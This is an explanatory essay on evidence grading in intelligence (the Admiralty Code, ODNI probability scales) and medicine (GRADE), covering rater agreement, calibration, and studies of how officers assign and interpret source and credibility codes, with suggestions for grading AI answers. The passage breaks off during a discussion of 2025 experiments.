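# Evidence grading in intelligence and medicine, and what it offers for AI answers

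## What does an evidence grade say, and how can it be checked?

An evidence grade is a category, such as "high" or "low", for how much support a claim has, which is separate from whether the claim is true. Intelligence services grade their sources and reports, often with the Admiralty Code, which pairs a letter for the source with a number for the report. In medicine, grades apply to whole bodies of research, most often under a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). In both fields, the person who acts on a claim, such as a commander or a doctor, rarely has time to review the evidence and relies on the grade instead. People who ask AI systems questions are in much the same position, but the answers they get often have no grades.

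Suppose someone asks an AI system which medicines help with low back pain. It replies that paracetamol does not relieve a new episode, that anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen slightly reduce pain that has lasted for months, and that opioids slightly reduce it too. It states all three claims in the same tone, although the research behind them is very uneven. *Pharmacological treatments for low back pain in adults* (Cashin, Wand and colleagues, 2023) brought together seven earlier reviews with 103 studies and 22,238 participants. In acute pain, paracetamol and placebo differed by 0.49 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the reviewers had high certainty in that evidence. They had low certainty in the evidence for anti-inflammatory drugs in chronic pain, and their ratings for opioids in chronic pain ranged from very low to high.

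Cochrane, which published the overview, kept a little of this unevenness in its summary for the public, where it wrote that paracetamol "had no effect on pain" and that anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen, "may reduce pain". A paraphrase that drops the "may" removes the only sign of the difference. If each sentence had a grade beside it, the reader would know that one more good trial could easily overturn the statement about ibuprofen but would probably do little to change the one about paracetamol.

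### Four things a label can express

A grade of "high" beside a sentence is ambiguous until someone states what it rates. It could rate the source's standing, meaning its past record, expertise or official role. That is useful when a reader knows nothing else, but sources of high standing sometimes make claims that turn out to be wrong. *Efficacy of paracetamol, diclofenac and advice for acute low back pain*, the 2017 design paper for a Dutch trial, describes clinical guidelines from many countries as in clear agreement on first-line care for acute back pain. Most of them included a simple painkiller such as paracetamol, and the Dutch College of General Practitioners made paracetamol its first choice of drug. An AI answer that cited those guidelines in 2017 would have been using about the most respectable sources available, but the evidence Cashin and colleagues assembled shows that paracetamol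 does no better than placebo.

Support for the claim is a separate matter. It depends on how many studies there are, how well the researchers ran them, how directly they bear on the question, and exactly which claim the rater has in mind. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GRADE working group defines certainty of evidence as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. Suppose a panel decides that patients care about a change in pain only if it is at least 10 points. From the same studies, the panel can be very sure that paracetamol's effect is smaller than 10 points but less sure that it is exactly zero.

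An evidence grade also differs from a probability. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, which anyone can check by tossing it a thousand times. Someone who has no idea whether an untested drug works might also put the chance at one half, but the first trial could change that estimate a lot, while another hundred tosses would hardly change the coin's. A probability is also based on what the person estimating it already knew, so a claim with no studies behind it can still be very likely.

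In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) base the strength of advice built on a claim on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, and what patients value. They generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, lists five exceptions. One is a life-threatening situation. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza, on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because the disease kills many patients and no other treatment worked. Another is a treatment with a doubtful benefit and a known harm, which can justify strong advice against it. In all five, a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved its recommendation wrong.

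These exceptions are common. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined a set of Irish national guidelines and found that 78 of 151 strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. A reader who took "strongly recommended" to mean "well proven" would have been wrong about half the time. Some guidelines guard against this mistake by labeling the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the advice separately. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* does this for each recommendation, and also uses "clinicians should" for strong advice and "clinicians can consider" for conditional advice. Where the panel relied on its own consensus, it printed "Clinical Consensus" in place of a certainty rating.

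A well-supported claim can be false even when the grading is done properly. Hydroxyprogesterone caproate, sold as Makena, is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature birth. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* describes a double-blind randomised trial in 463 such women, in which 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo. In 2011 the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the drug on condition that the manufacturer run a confirmatory study. In the later trial the figures were 11% and 11.5%. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023 because the drug was "no longer shown to be effective".

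In 2011, a good trial supported the claim that the drug prevents premature births, and the claim that it has no effect had almost no support. Twelve years later, the claim of no effect looked much more likely. It is still not certain, because the women in the later trial had a far lower risk to begin with, and the drug might help only those at high risk. Someone who called the drug's benefit well supported in 2011 read the evidence correctly but was probably wrong about the drug. One such failure is weak evidence against a grading system. If nine in ten highly graded claims hold up, one in ten should still fail, so checking the system requires a large number of grades.

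### Comparing grades with other grades

The easiest checks can be done without knowing the truth. Inter-rater agreement measures how often different raters give the same item the same grade. Test-retest consistency measures how often one rater, human or machine, gives the same item the same grade again later. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that some raters are stricter than others, while a single rater's repeated judgements usually differ only in when they were made. A rater can therefore be perfectly consistent over time and still disagree with everyone else.

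A grade is useful only if different raters agree on it. If it depends on who assigns it, it reflects the rater rather than the claim. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Better Together* that there is no point in asking whether the quality standards for US intelligence reports lead to better estimates until different assessors apply the standards in the same way.

But agreement does not make a grade correct. The back pain guidelines agreed with one another about paracetamol. Raters who all graded claims by the fame of the journal would agree almost perfectly and might all be wrong. Vanbelle and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. On average, any two of the five agree on 73% of recordings. Removing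 the fifth doctor raises that figure to 88%, but it may not improve the diagnosis, because that doctor may have been the only one to notice something.

Raw percentage agreement also overstates how consistently raters grade when one grade is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label 100 claims "strong" or "weak", as follows.

| | Rater B: strong | Rater B: weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
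| Rater A: strong | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: weak | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 claims, so observed agreement is 0.85. But both say "strong" nearly all the time, and two people who did that at random would agree often. Rater A says "strong" for 88% of claims and rater B for 87%, so by luck alone both would say it for 0.88 × 0.87, or about 77% of claims. Both would say "weak" for 0.12 × 0.13, or about 2%. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.78. Kappa, the usual correction, measures how much of the room above chance the raters have filled:

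kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 when calculated from unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A widely used scale of verbal labels classes 0.31 as "fair". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study that uses this scale, acknowledges that the boundaries between its labels are arbitrary.

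In the table, rater A called 12 claims weak and rater B called 13 weak, but only 5 claims were on both lists. The raters therefore mostly disagree about which claims are weak, which the 85% agreement figure doesn't show. This is a practical problem if the label is meant to warn readers off badly supported claims.

Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Two of the obstetricians in the hypothetical case also agree on exactly 85% of recordings, yet their kappa is 0.69, because they call 30% and 45% of recordings abnormal and so would agree less often by chance. Vanbelle and colleagues note that kappa can be close to 0 at 85% agreement when the items are nearly all alike. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. If chance means that each rater tosses a fair coin, both pairs score 0.70. Kappas from two studies are hard to compare without knowing how common each grade was.

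For scales with more than two grades, weighted kappa counts large disagreements, such as "high" against "very low", more heavily than ones between neighbouring grades.

### What more raters can and cannot repair

When single raters are inconsistent, the obvious remedy is to average several. A standard model treats each rating as a true value plus a random error. Reliability, written r, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Averaging k raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the error variance by k, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

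reliability of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4 and three raters, this gives 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. Each additional rater raises the result by less. Six raters would reach 0.80, and it would take about fourteen to pass 0.90.

The formula does well on real data. Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people, all with graduate training in the humanities, score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against the official US standards. The raters trained together for two hours and then scored alone. The reliability of a single rater was 0.366, which the researchers class as poor. The formula predicts from that figure a reliability of 0.63 for an average of three raters and 0.90 for all fifteen, and the researchers measured 0.608 and 0.897. They also found that dropping one criterion, on the use of visual information, raised the reliability of three raters to 0.759, almost as much as doubling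 the number of raters would.

All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* relaxes the common assumption that test items are interchangeable, but still requires uncorrelated errors. In grading, that requirement is easy to break, because raters may rely on the same textbook or the same misleading summary of the study, and repeated runs of one AI model share the same training.

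Suppose real differences account for 0.4 of the variation in each rating and error for 0.6, and all raters share half of that error. Two raters will then correlate at 0.7, because shared error raises the correlation just as real differences do. Putting 0.7 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.88 for the average of three raters, but only half the variation in that average reflects real differences. That share never exceeds 0.57, however many raters are added.

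### Comparing grades with outcomes

Only outcomes can expose an error that all the raters share. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that turn out true. For example, about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster rates as 80% likely turn out true. A grade like "moderate" can't be tested for calibration until someone assigns it a probability.

Predictive validity, the extent to which higher grades go with findings that last, is a less demanding standard than calibration. Suppose 70 of 100 high-graded findings survive later research, compared with 40 of 100 low-graded ones. The grades separate better findings from worse, but readers who take "high" to mean 95% sure will be badly overconfident because they misunderstand the word. Ratings can also be calibrated without having predictive validity. Since 110 of the 200 findings survived, a rater who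 gave each one a probability of 55% would be perfectly calibrated, but the ratings wouldn't help anyone choose between the findings.

Outcomes take time to arrive, and the grade itself can affect them. After Makena was approved, American doctors adopted it as standard care. The confirmatory trial then struggled to recruit in the United States, where women could already get the drug. Only 22% of the participants came from there, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine. Early confidence in the drug had changed who took part in the trial, which is one reason doctors could still argue about what the trial had refuted.

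## How do intelligence services grade sources, reports and judgements?

Intelligence officers usually have to grade a report before anyone knows whether it is true, and in many cases nobody ever finds out. British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War to deal with this. According to Pangea Research's guide for practitioners, *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, the Director of Naval Intelligence was receiving a flood of reports from ships, agents and allied services in 1939 and needed to evaluate them without writing a long caveat for each. The code reduced the caveat to a letter and a number. NATO later adopted it, and some police and corporate analysts now use it too.

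### The letters and the numbers

The letter rates source reliability, and the number rates information credibility. The ratification draft of NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a manual of intelligence procedures, gives a label for each grade but no criteria. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists the published edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), as inactive, so newer doctrine may differ. The criteria below come from an older agreement, STANAG 2022, as reproduced in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation and their Applicability to Priority Intelligence* by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues. STANAG 2511, from 2003, uses much the same wording.

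| Letter | Label | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source that the service can depend on |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but with some doubt in particular cases |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasionally used in the past, and worth some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used in the past, and unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past, and unworthy of any confidence |
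| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |

| Number | Label | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely credible | The information certainly comes from a different source than what the service already had on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is not guaranteed, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the information likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a higher grade, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
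| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or the target's established behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Positively contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with established behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for comparison |

The older agreements labelled grade 1 "confirmed by other sources". This was arguably better than "completely credible", which indicates only how much to believe the report, because an officer could check whether a second source existed.

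NATO acknowledges that the rating depends partly on the evaluator's subjective judgement. Ulicny and colleagues mention a military data standard, JC3IEDM, that defines "not usually reliable" as less than 70% accurate over time. A source that is right 60% of the time would get a D under that standard, although NATO's criterion for a D is that the source has been unreliable more often than not. The numbers are also open to interpretation. Pangea Research gives a 4 to a police tip about crime in an area where the analyst has no other information. That tip conflicts with nothing, so by the criteria in the table it should get a 6.

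Past accuracy is also hard to count. Ulicny and colleagues compare a source who correctly reports that a man is in a café with one who correctly reports that an army is preparing to invade. Each has made one true report, but the second is worth far more. *From Unreliable Sources*, a critique of intelligence methods based on probability theory, describes how an adversary could exploit this by feeding a service true but trivial reports through one agent, which would earn the agent an excellent letter grade for reliability, and then passing along a single damaging lie.

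### Why two scales, and why F and 6 are not the bottom

NATO instructs evaluators to rate a source's reliability and a report's credibility independently, because a source's record does not determine whether a particular report is true. A trusted agent, for example, may pass on a rumour. If the evaluator gave a report a better credibility rating because its source was reliable, a reader who sees both ratings would count the source's record twice. In experiments, analysts have found it hard to keep the two ratings independent.

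F and 6, the last grades in each list, mean that the analyst has too little information to judge. The worst grades are E and 5. An E requires a record of failure. A new source has no record, so it gets an F and may still prove to be excellent. A 5 requires evidence against the report, and if the analyst has nothing to compare the report with, it gets a 6. A reader who took F6 to mean "almost certainly false" would dismiss a new agent's first report whenever there was nothing to check it against.

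Still, a grade of "unknown" doesn't help much when it applies to nearly everything. Pangea Research calls F6 the most common code in work with open sources such as social media. An established account with a verified identity and an anonymous account created that morning both get an F, even though any sensible analyst would trust them differently. Ulicny and colleagues think it unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspicious, since people routinely estimate, from indirect evidence, how far to trust a stranger.

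### A worked example

Suppose a harbour worker reports that a submarine left port on Monday night. He has usually been right, so the service grades him B as a source. No one else has reported the departure, but the submarine has sailed on Mondays before, so the service grades the report 3, and the full code is B3. If the service had known nothing about the submarine's habits, the code would have been B6.

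On Wednesday a shopkeeper the service has never used reports the same departure. The two reports agree, but the analyst cannot be sure they are independent. If she thinks that together they make the departure likely enough, she raises the number on the harbour worker's report to 2, and the code becomes B2. A stricter analyst would leave it at 3 until she knew more about the shopkeeper. Either way, the letter stays B because the harbour worker's record has not changed.

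The next day she learns that the shopkeeper heard the story from the harbour worker. Only one person saw anything, so the number goes back to 3 and the code to B3.

On Friday she receives a satellite photograph, taken early on Tuesday, that shows the submarine's berth empty. The people who took it knew nothing of the harbour worker, so it independently confirms the report. The number improves to 1 and the code becomes B1. The letter has stayed B throughout, since one confirmed report is not enough to earn the harbour worker an A, though a long run of them might be.

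Wednesday's mistake was circular reporting, in which one piece of information comes back to the analyst by another route and looks like confirmation. NATO warns that many intermediate organisations may retransmit a report from one source, making it look like several. It tells units to keep other units' intelligence out of their own reports until the analysts who combine all the sources have processed it. This also leaves an audit trail back to whoever first made the observation.

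A false confirmation can make an analyst much too confident. Suppose the submarine sails on one Monday in five, and the harbour worker is eight times as likely to report a departure when there has been one as when there has not. Before his report, the odds of a departure are 1 to 4. His report raises them eightfold to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. An analyst who took the shopkeeper for an equally good independent witness would multiply the odds by 8 again and reach 16 to 1, or 94%. But the shopkeeper would have repeated the story whether it was true or not, so his report should leave the probability at 67%. If the satellite photograph is as informative as the harbour worker's report, the analyst can properly raise the probability to 94% on Friday.

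The independence of sources can matter more than their quality. *From Unreliable Sources* describes a hypothetical officer who needs a seven-digit code. His source can't remember it, so the officer asks him to blurt out any number. The answer is almost worthless. But if a second source, asked separately, blurts out the same seven digits, the chance of them matching by coincidence is one in ten million. The officer would then have good reason to believe the number, provided he had ruled out a common origin, such as a local taxi firm's telephone number. Adversaries exploit this by planting reports that agree with one another to create the appearance of confirmation.

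The Admiralty Code has no rule for combining the two characters, or several reports, into one conclusion, so it is unclear whether a C2 deserves more trust than a B3. Ulicny and colleagues suggest that two independent reports that the same thing is true, one graded B2 and the other B4, should perhaps yield a B3, but they describe the full set of rules as an open issue. *From Unreliable Sources* proposes using Bayes' theorem to combine the grades. The number would become the probability of the claim before the report arrived, and the letter would become the probability that the source would make such a report if the claim were true. The analyst would multiply the two and divide by the overall probability of receiving the report. The submarine example uses this calculation, which requires figures that an intelligence service seldom has.

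### Words for probability

Commanders and ministers usually read a finished judgement, in which analysts have combined many graded reports. These judgements are often about the future, so no source can confirm them. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes how differently people could understand their wording. In March 1951 the US Board of National Estimates, on which Kent sat, issued an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, because he and his staff had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to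 80 up to 80 to 20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give words for probability fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify. They then started from the numbers and defined five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They kept "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Because the word was not meant to express odds, they ruled out phrases such as "a distinct possibility", and Kent disliked the Admiralty Code's rating of 3, which puts "possibly true" in the middle of a scale of odds.

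Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent conceded this point and deplored it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary for the whole community, but the Defense Intelligence Agency later printed the table inside the covers of its estimates (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*).

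In January 1976 that agency went further and tried a double grade. Analysts put a percentage on each judgement and added a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. The low response rate makes the survey weak evidence of what readers in general wanted, but it led the agency to keep the percentages and drop the letters that July.

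### The current American standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for finished analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts who express a probability in words to use one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
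| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, on matters such as an ombudsman's office and annual training, but has not changed the scale. NATO's manual uses a different scale, with five bands. An estimate of 58% is "likely" on the American scale and an "even chance" on NATO's, while 85% is "very likely" on the American scale and "likely" on NATO's. A reader who sees only the word therefore has to know which scale the writer used.

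A practitioner who has written or edited thousands of assessments reports in The Cipher Brief that very few of them used the American scale, and complains that its distinctions are too fine. That complaint seems exaggerated, since the five bands between the extremes are 10 to 25 percentage points wide. The scale's rare use is more worrying, because readers who look up the official range for "likely" will get a false impression of precision if the analyst meant the word in its everyday sense.

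ODNI also asks analysts to explain their confidence in the basis for a judgement. Confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An analyst might write that the submarine will probably sail next Monday and then, in a separate sentence, that she has low confidence in this judgement because her only source is a harbour worker.

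The American rules describe sources in prose, where the Admiralty Code uses two characters. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, governs citations in finished analysis. It provides for a "source descriptor", which *Show Your Work*, by Pangea Research, explains as a short narrative of whatever affects one source's quality or credibility. Directive 203 lists things the descriptor might cover, including the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which sources matter most to the main judgements. These descriptions take longer to read than "B2", but the reader learns why the analyst doubts a source. Analysts may also append references for background reading, but not merely to show how widely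 they searched.

Official rules on AI output are recent. Federal News Network reported that on 2 December 2024 ODNI signed a standard for citing open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services. MeriTalk reported that it also covers generative tools. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025) requires that people who receive intelligence data be told, for example by a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced it. ODNI allows exceptions for security and to protect sources. Staff remain accountable for any analysis they derive from AI, and must be able to challenge or reject the AI's findings.

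A watermark of this kind shows where the data came from but not how well supported it is, so it does only part of what a source descriptor does. The rules may also change. According to ODNI's *Policies* page, the intelligence community's policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

### Can confidence be separate from probability?

Analysts disagree about whether a confidence level adds anything to a probability. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, traced the dispute in a paper written in 2019. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which proved badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty or confidence properly. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required confidence levels but did not define them, so agencies used different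 criteria. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

The paper calls probability and confidence "separate but not separable". Using invented countries, it says that analysts could plausibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that it would be nonsense to have low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade. Critics of the official position argue that an estimate of 99% can rise by only one point, so an analyst who thinks the true figure could easily be 60% should not write 99%.

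Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, defended the distinction between probability and confidence in guidance he issued in 2013. He described probability as the likelihood that an event will occur, and confidence as how convinced the analyst is of the judgement, which mainly reflects trust in the sources. The usual argument for keeping both is that confidence describes how far new information could move the estimate. By that measure, a 50% estimate that an untested drug will work deserves less confidence than a 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads.

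This argument works well for estimates near the middle of the scale but badly for estimates near the ends. If an analyst's estimates are consistent, her current estimate must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. If she expected new information to move her estimate in a particular direction on average, she should have moved it already. Suppose her estimate is 99% and she thinks there is a probability q that new information will lower it to 50% or less. Even if the estimate rises to 100% in every other case, the average can't exceed 0.5q + (1 − q). This must be at least 0.99, so q can be at most 0.02. From 50%, by contrast, she could be certain that tomorrow's report will move her to either 0 or 100%, or certain that it won't change her estimate at all. If low confidence means that the estimate could easily move a long way,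 an analyst can attach it to "roughly even chance" but not to "almost certain".

Defenders can still draw on Cardillo's definition, because trust in the sources is not quite the same as resistance to new information. Someone can be almost certain that an airliner landed safely although no source has reported on that flight. If confidence measures only the reporting on the case at hand, confidence is low here even though the probability is very high. Critics can reply that the safety record of other flights is also very good evidence. Whether the Sylvania example is nonsense therefore depends on which evidence the confidence level is meant to describe, and Directive 203 does not settle that.

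An analyst can often include her doubts about a source in the probability itself. Suppose an invasion is 99% likely if an intercepted order is genuine and 50% likely if it is fake, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that it is genuine. Her estimate should be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%. She would then write "very likely" where she might otherwise have written "almost certain" with low confidence, but readers could not tell from the single figure how much it depends on one document.

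The National Intelligence University set out four options: improve the guidance on confidence levels, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. It noted that most products seemed to default to "moderate", and readers learn little from a label that hardly varies. Directive 203 already asks analysts for something more useful alongside the label, which is to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change it. In the invasion example, a reader would learn that the estimate depends on the intercepted order, and that proof that the order was forged would lower it to 50%.

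## How consistently do analysts assign and read intelligence grades?

Some officers assign Admiralty codes badly, giving nearly every report the same one, just as some analysts label nearly every judgement "moderate". Analysts may also misread the codes, for example by taking "possibly true" to mean 40% when the officer who wrote it meant 80%. Training officers to assign codes more carefully would do little to prevent such misreadings, so the two errors need separate study.

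### Assigning a code

In the late 1960s, US Army researchers wanted to know what officers would enter into the Tactical Operations System, a computer system the Army was building for battlefield information. *Certitude judgments in an operational environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) examined the messages that two divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. According to the summary in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), officers rated fewer than half of the spot reports, the short accounts that troops and patrols send in. Of the ratings they gave, 87% paired a letter with its matching number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

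A reader learns very little from a grade this common. If two officers each gave it to 74% of reports at random, they would still both give it to 55% of the reports.

Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, report that officers left the ratings off when they had to write on plain paper instead of a standard form. The new computer system rejected any message that lacked either rating. A rule like that puts a code on every report, but an officer in a hurry can type B2 without evaluating the report.

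Some of the bunching may have been reasonable. Samet points out that when an officer knows only who sent a report, the best estimate of its truth is the source's record. If the source is usually right, the report is probably true, so the officer would grade it B2. The exercise may also have been easy, since Ringel and colleagues note that scenarios rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive information. But an officer who works out the number from the letter ignores the instruction to judge them independently, and if he has nothing to compare the report with, he should give it a 6.

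Baker and Mace found stronger evidence of error in a follow-up that compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school on about 15% of letters and 49% of numbers. The school's answers were only the instructors' judgements, but officers who had just studied the scheme under those instructors should have matched them more often. The number is probably harder to assign because the officer must compare the report with everything else known about the subject, whereas the letter depends only on the source's record.

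The Army tried to help with flow charts that led officers through yes-or-no questions to a code. One version followed the field manual, and another used suggestions from teachers at the intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany. Neither made officers faster or more accurate. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence officers did not have time for such a scheme, even with the steps laid out. Students at the school did agree to a significant extent when asked to pick the four most important spot reports from a batch, then the next four. This suggests that officers shared some sense of a report's value that the codes did not capture, although importance is not the same as credibility.

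Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978), in *The structure of combat intelligence ratings*, found that raters seemed to use the source's letter as a cue for the report's number, but not the reverse. This is the double counting that NATO's rule is supposed to prevent. The reader can't detect it, because a 2 that the officer copied from a B looks the same as a 2 based on earlier reports.

The vague criteria probably contribute to these errors, since "usually reliable" could describe a source who is right 60% or 90% of the time. Irwin and Mandel (2019) drew up a list of questions that analysts could routinely ask themselves when they evaluate information. Such a list might make the judgements more careful, but the Army's flow charts also used questions, and they made no difference.

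### What officers take a code to mean

Samet studied how 37 Army captains interpreted the rating codes. All had nearly finished a course for military intelligence officers, and 21 had used the ratings before, for a median of about a year. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart, with the field manual's explanation of the scales in front of them. Samet excluded another 12 officers, about a quarter of those who attended both sessions, because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results probably make officers look more consistent than they are.

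In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy would attack either camp X or camp Y, and chose between two reports, one pointing to each camp. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number, such as A3 against C1. They made 100 such choices and favoured the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain mostly favoured the better letter in both sessions.

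In another task, the captains read a report that their camp would be attacked the next day, and estimated the probability that it was true under each of 25 codes. The codes left out F and 6, which express no judgement. The average answers were as follows.

| Number | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed by other sources) | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 (probably true) | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
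| 3 (possibly true) | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 (doubtful) | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 (improbable) | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

Moving from 1 to 5 lowered the probability the captains assigned by 61 points on average, while moving from A to E lowered it by 28, so one step in the number counted for about as much as two steps in the letter. The letter still made a difference of 21 points when other sources had confirmed the report. The captains had some reason to keep the original source in mind, because the code doesn't show how good the confirming sources were.

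The table also shows the effect of double counting. Suppose a usually reliable source sends a report that deserves a 3, but the officer gives it a 2 because he trusts the source. The average captain would then put the probability at 81% instead of 67%, though there is no new evidence.

The captains largely agreed on the order of the codes. The rank correlation between two captains' orderings averaged 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. They disagreed much more about what each code meant. The highest and lowest probabilities they gave for a code were more than 40 points apart on average. "Possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80% when they saw only the number, and "fairly reliable" had the same range when they saw only the letter. If a commander would evacuate a camp when an attack was at least 60% likely, the decision would therefore depend on which captain read the report.

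Individual captains also contradicted themselves. According to a later account of the experiment, about a third of the comparisons were ambiguous or inconsistent between the two tasks, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. For example, a captain might choose E1 over A2 when picking a camp but later give A2 the higher probability. This doesn't show in the group averages. Based on the probabilities in the table, the report with the better number is the more probable one in about 80 of the 100 pairs, which is close to how often the captains chose it. The exceptions are all pairs whose numbers are one step apart, where a difference of several letters can outweigh the better number. A captain who chose by the number alone would contradict his own later estimates on those pairs.

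The captains also understood the scales differently. Ten of the 37 treated the letter and number as independent, as the field manual required. The other 27 expected them to match, with a C source most often paired with a 3. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently. On a quiz about the wording of the grades, the captains scored 64% overall and those with experience scored 71%. More than 80% blamed the scheme's problems on officers rather than on the scales, but most of the experiment's results point to the scales, since readers have to decide for themselves what probability a word like "possibly" stands for.

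### Are mismatched codes harder to read?

Most of these captains expected the letter and number to match, so a code such as A5, in which a completely reliable source reports something improbable, might leave a reader unsure which to follow. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) tested this with 57 intelligence analysts in two small experiments. They asked for the probability that information with a given code was accurate, then asked again later. Answers changed more for the mismatched codes A5 and E1 than for the matched codes A1 and E5. Analysts therefore seemed to interpret mismatched codes less consistently, which would be a serious fault in a scheme that needs those codes to convey information.

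Larger experiments in 2025 cast doubt on this result. The researchers recruited 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Everyone saw six codes with no report attached. Using sliders from 0 to 100, they rated each code twice for accuracy, informativeness and likelihood of use, and once for trustworthiness.

The researchers objected to how the earlier study measured error. Suppose an analyst's two answers about A1 average 95. Neither can be higher than 100, so they cannot be more than 10 points apart. If her two answers about A5 average 50, they could be up to 100 points apart. Answers about matched codes at the extremes, such as A1 and E5, tend to fall near the ends of the scale, so they would seem more consistent even if readers found those codes no easier. The measure used in 2023 did not correct for this.

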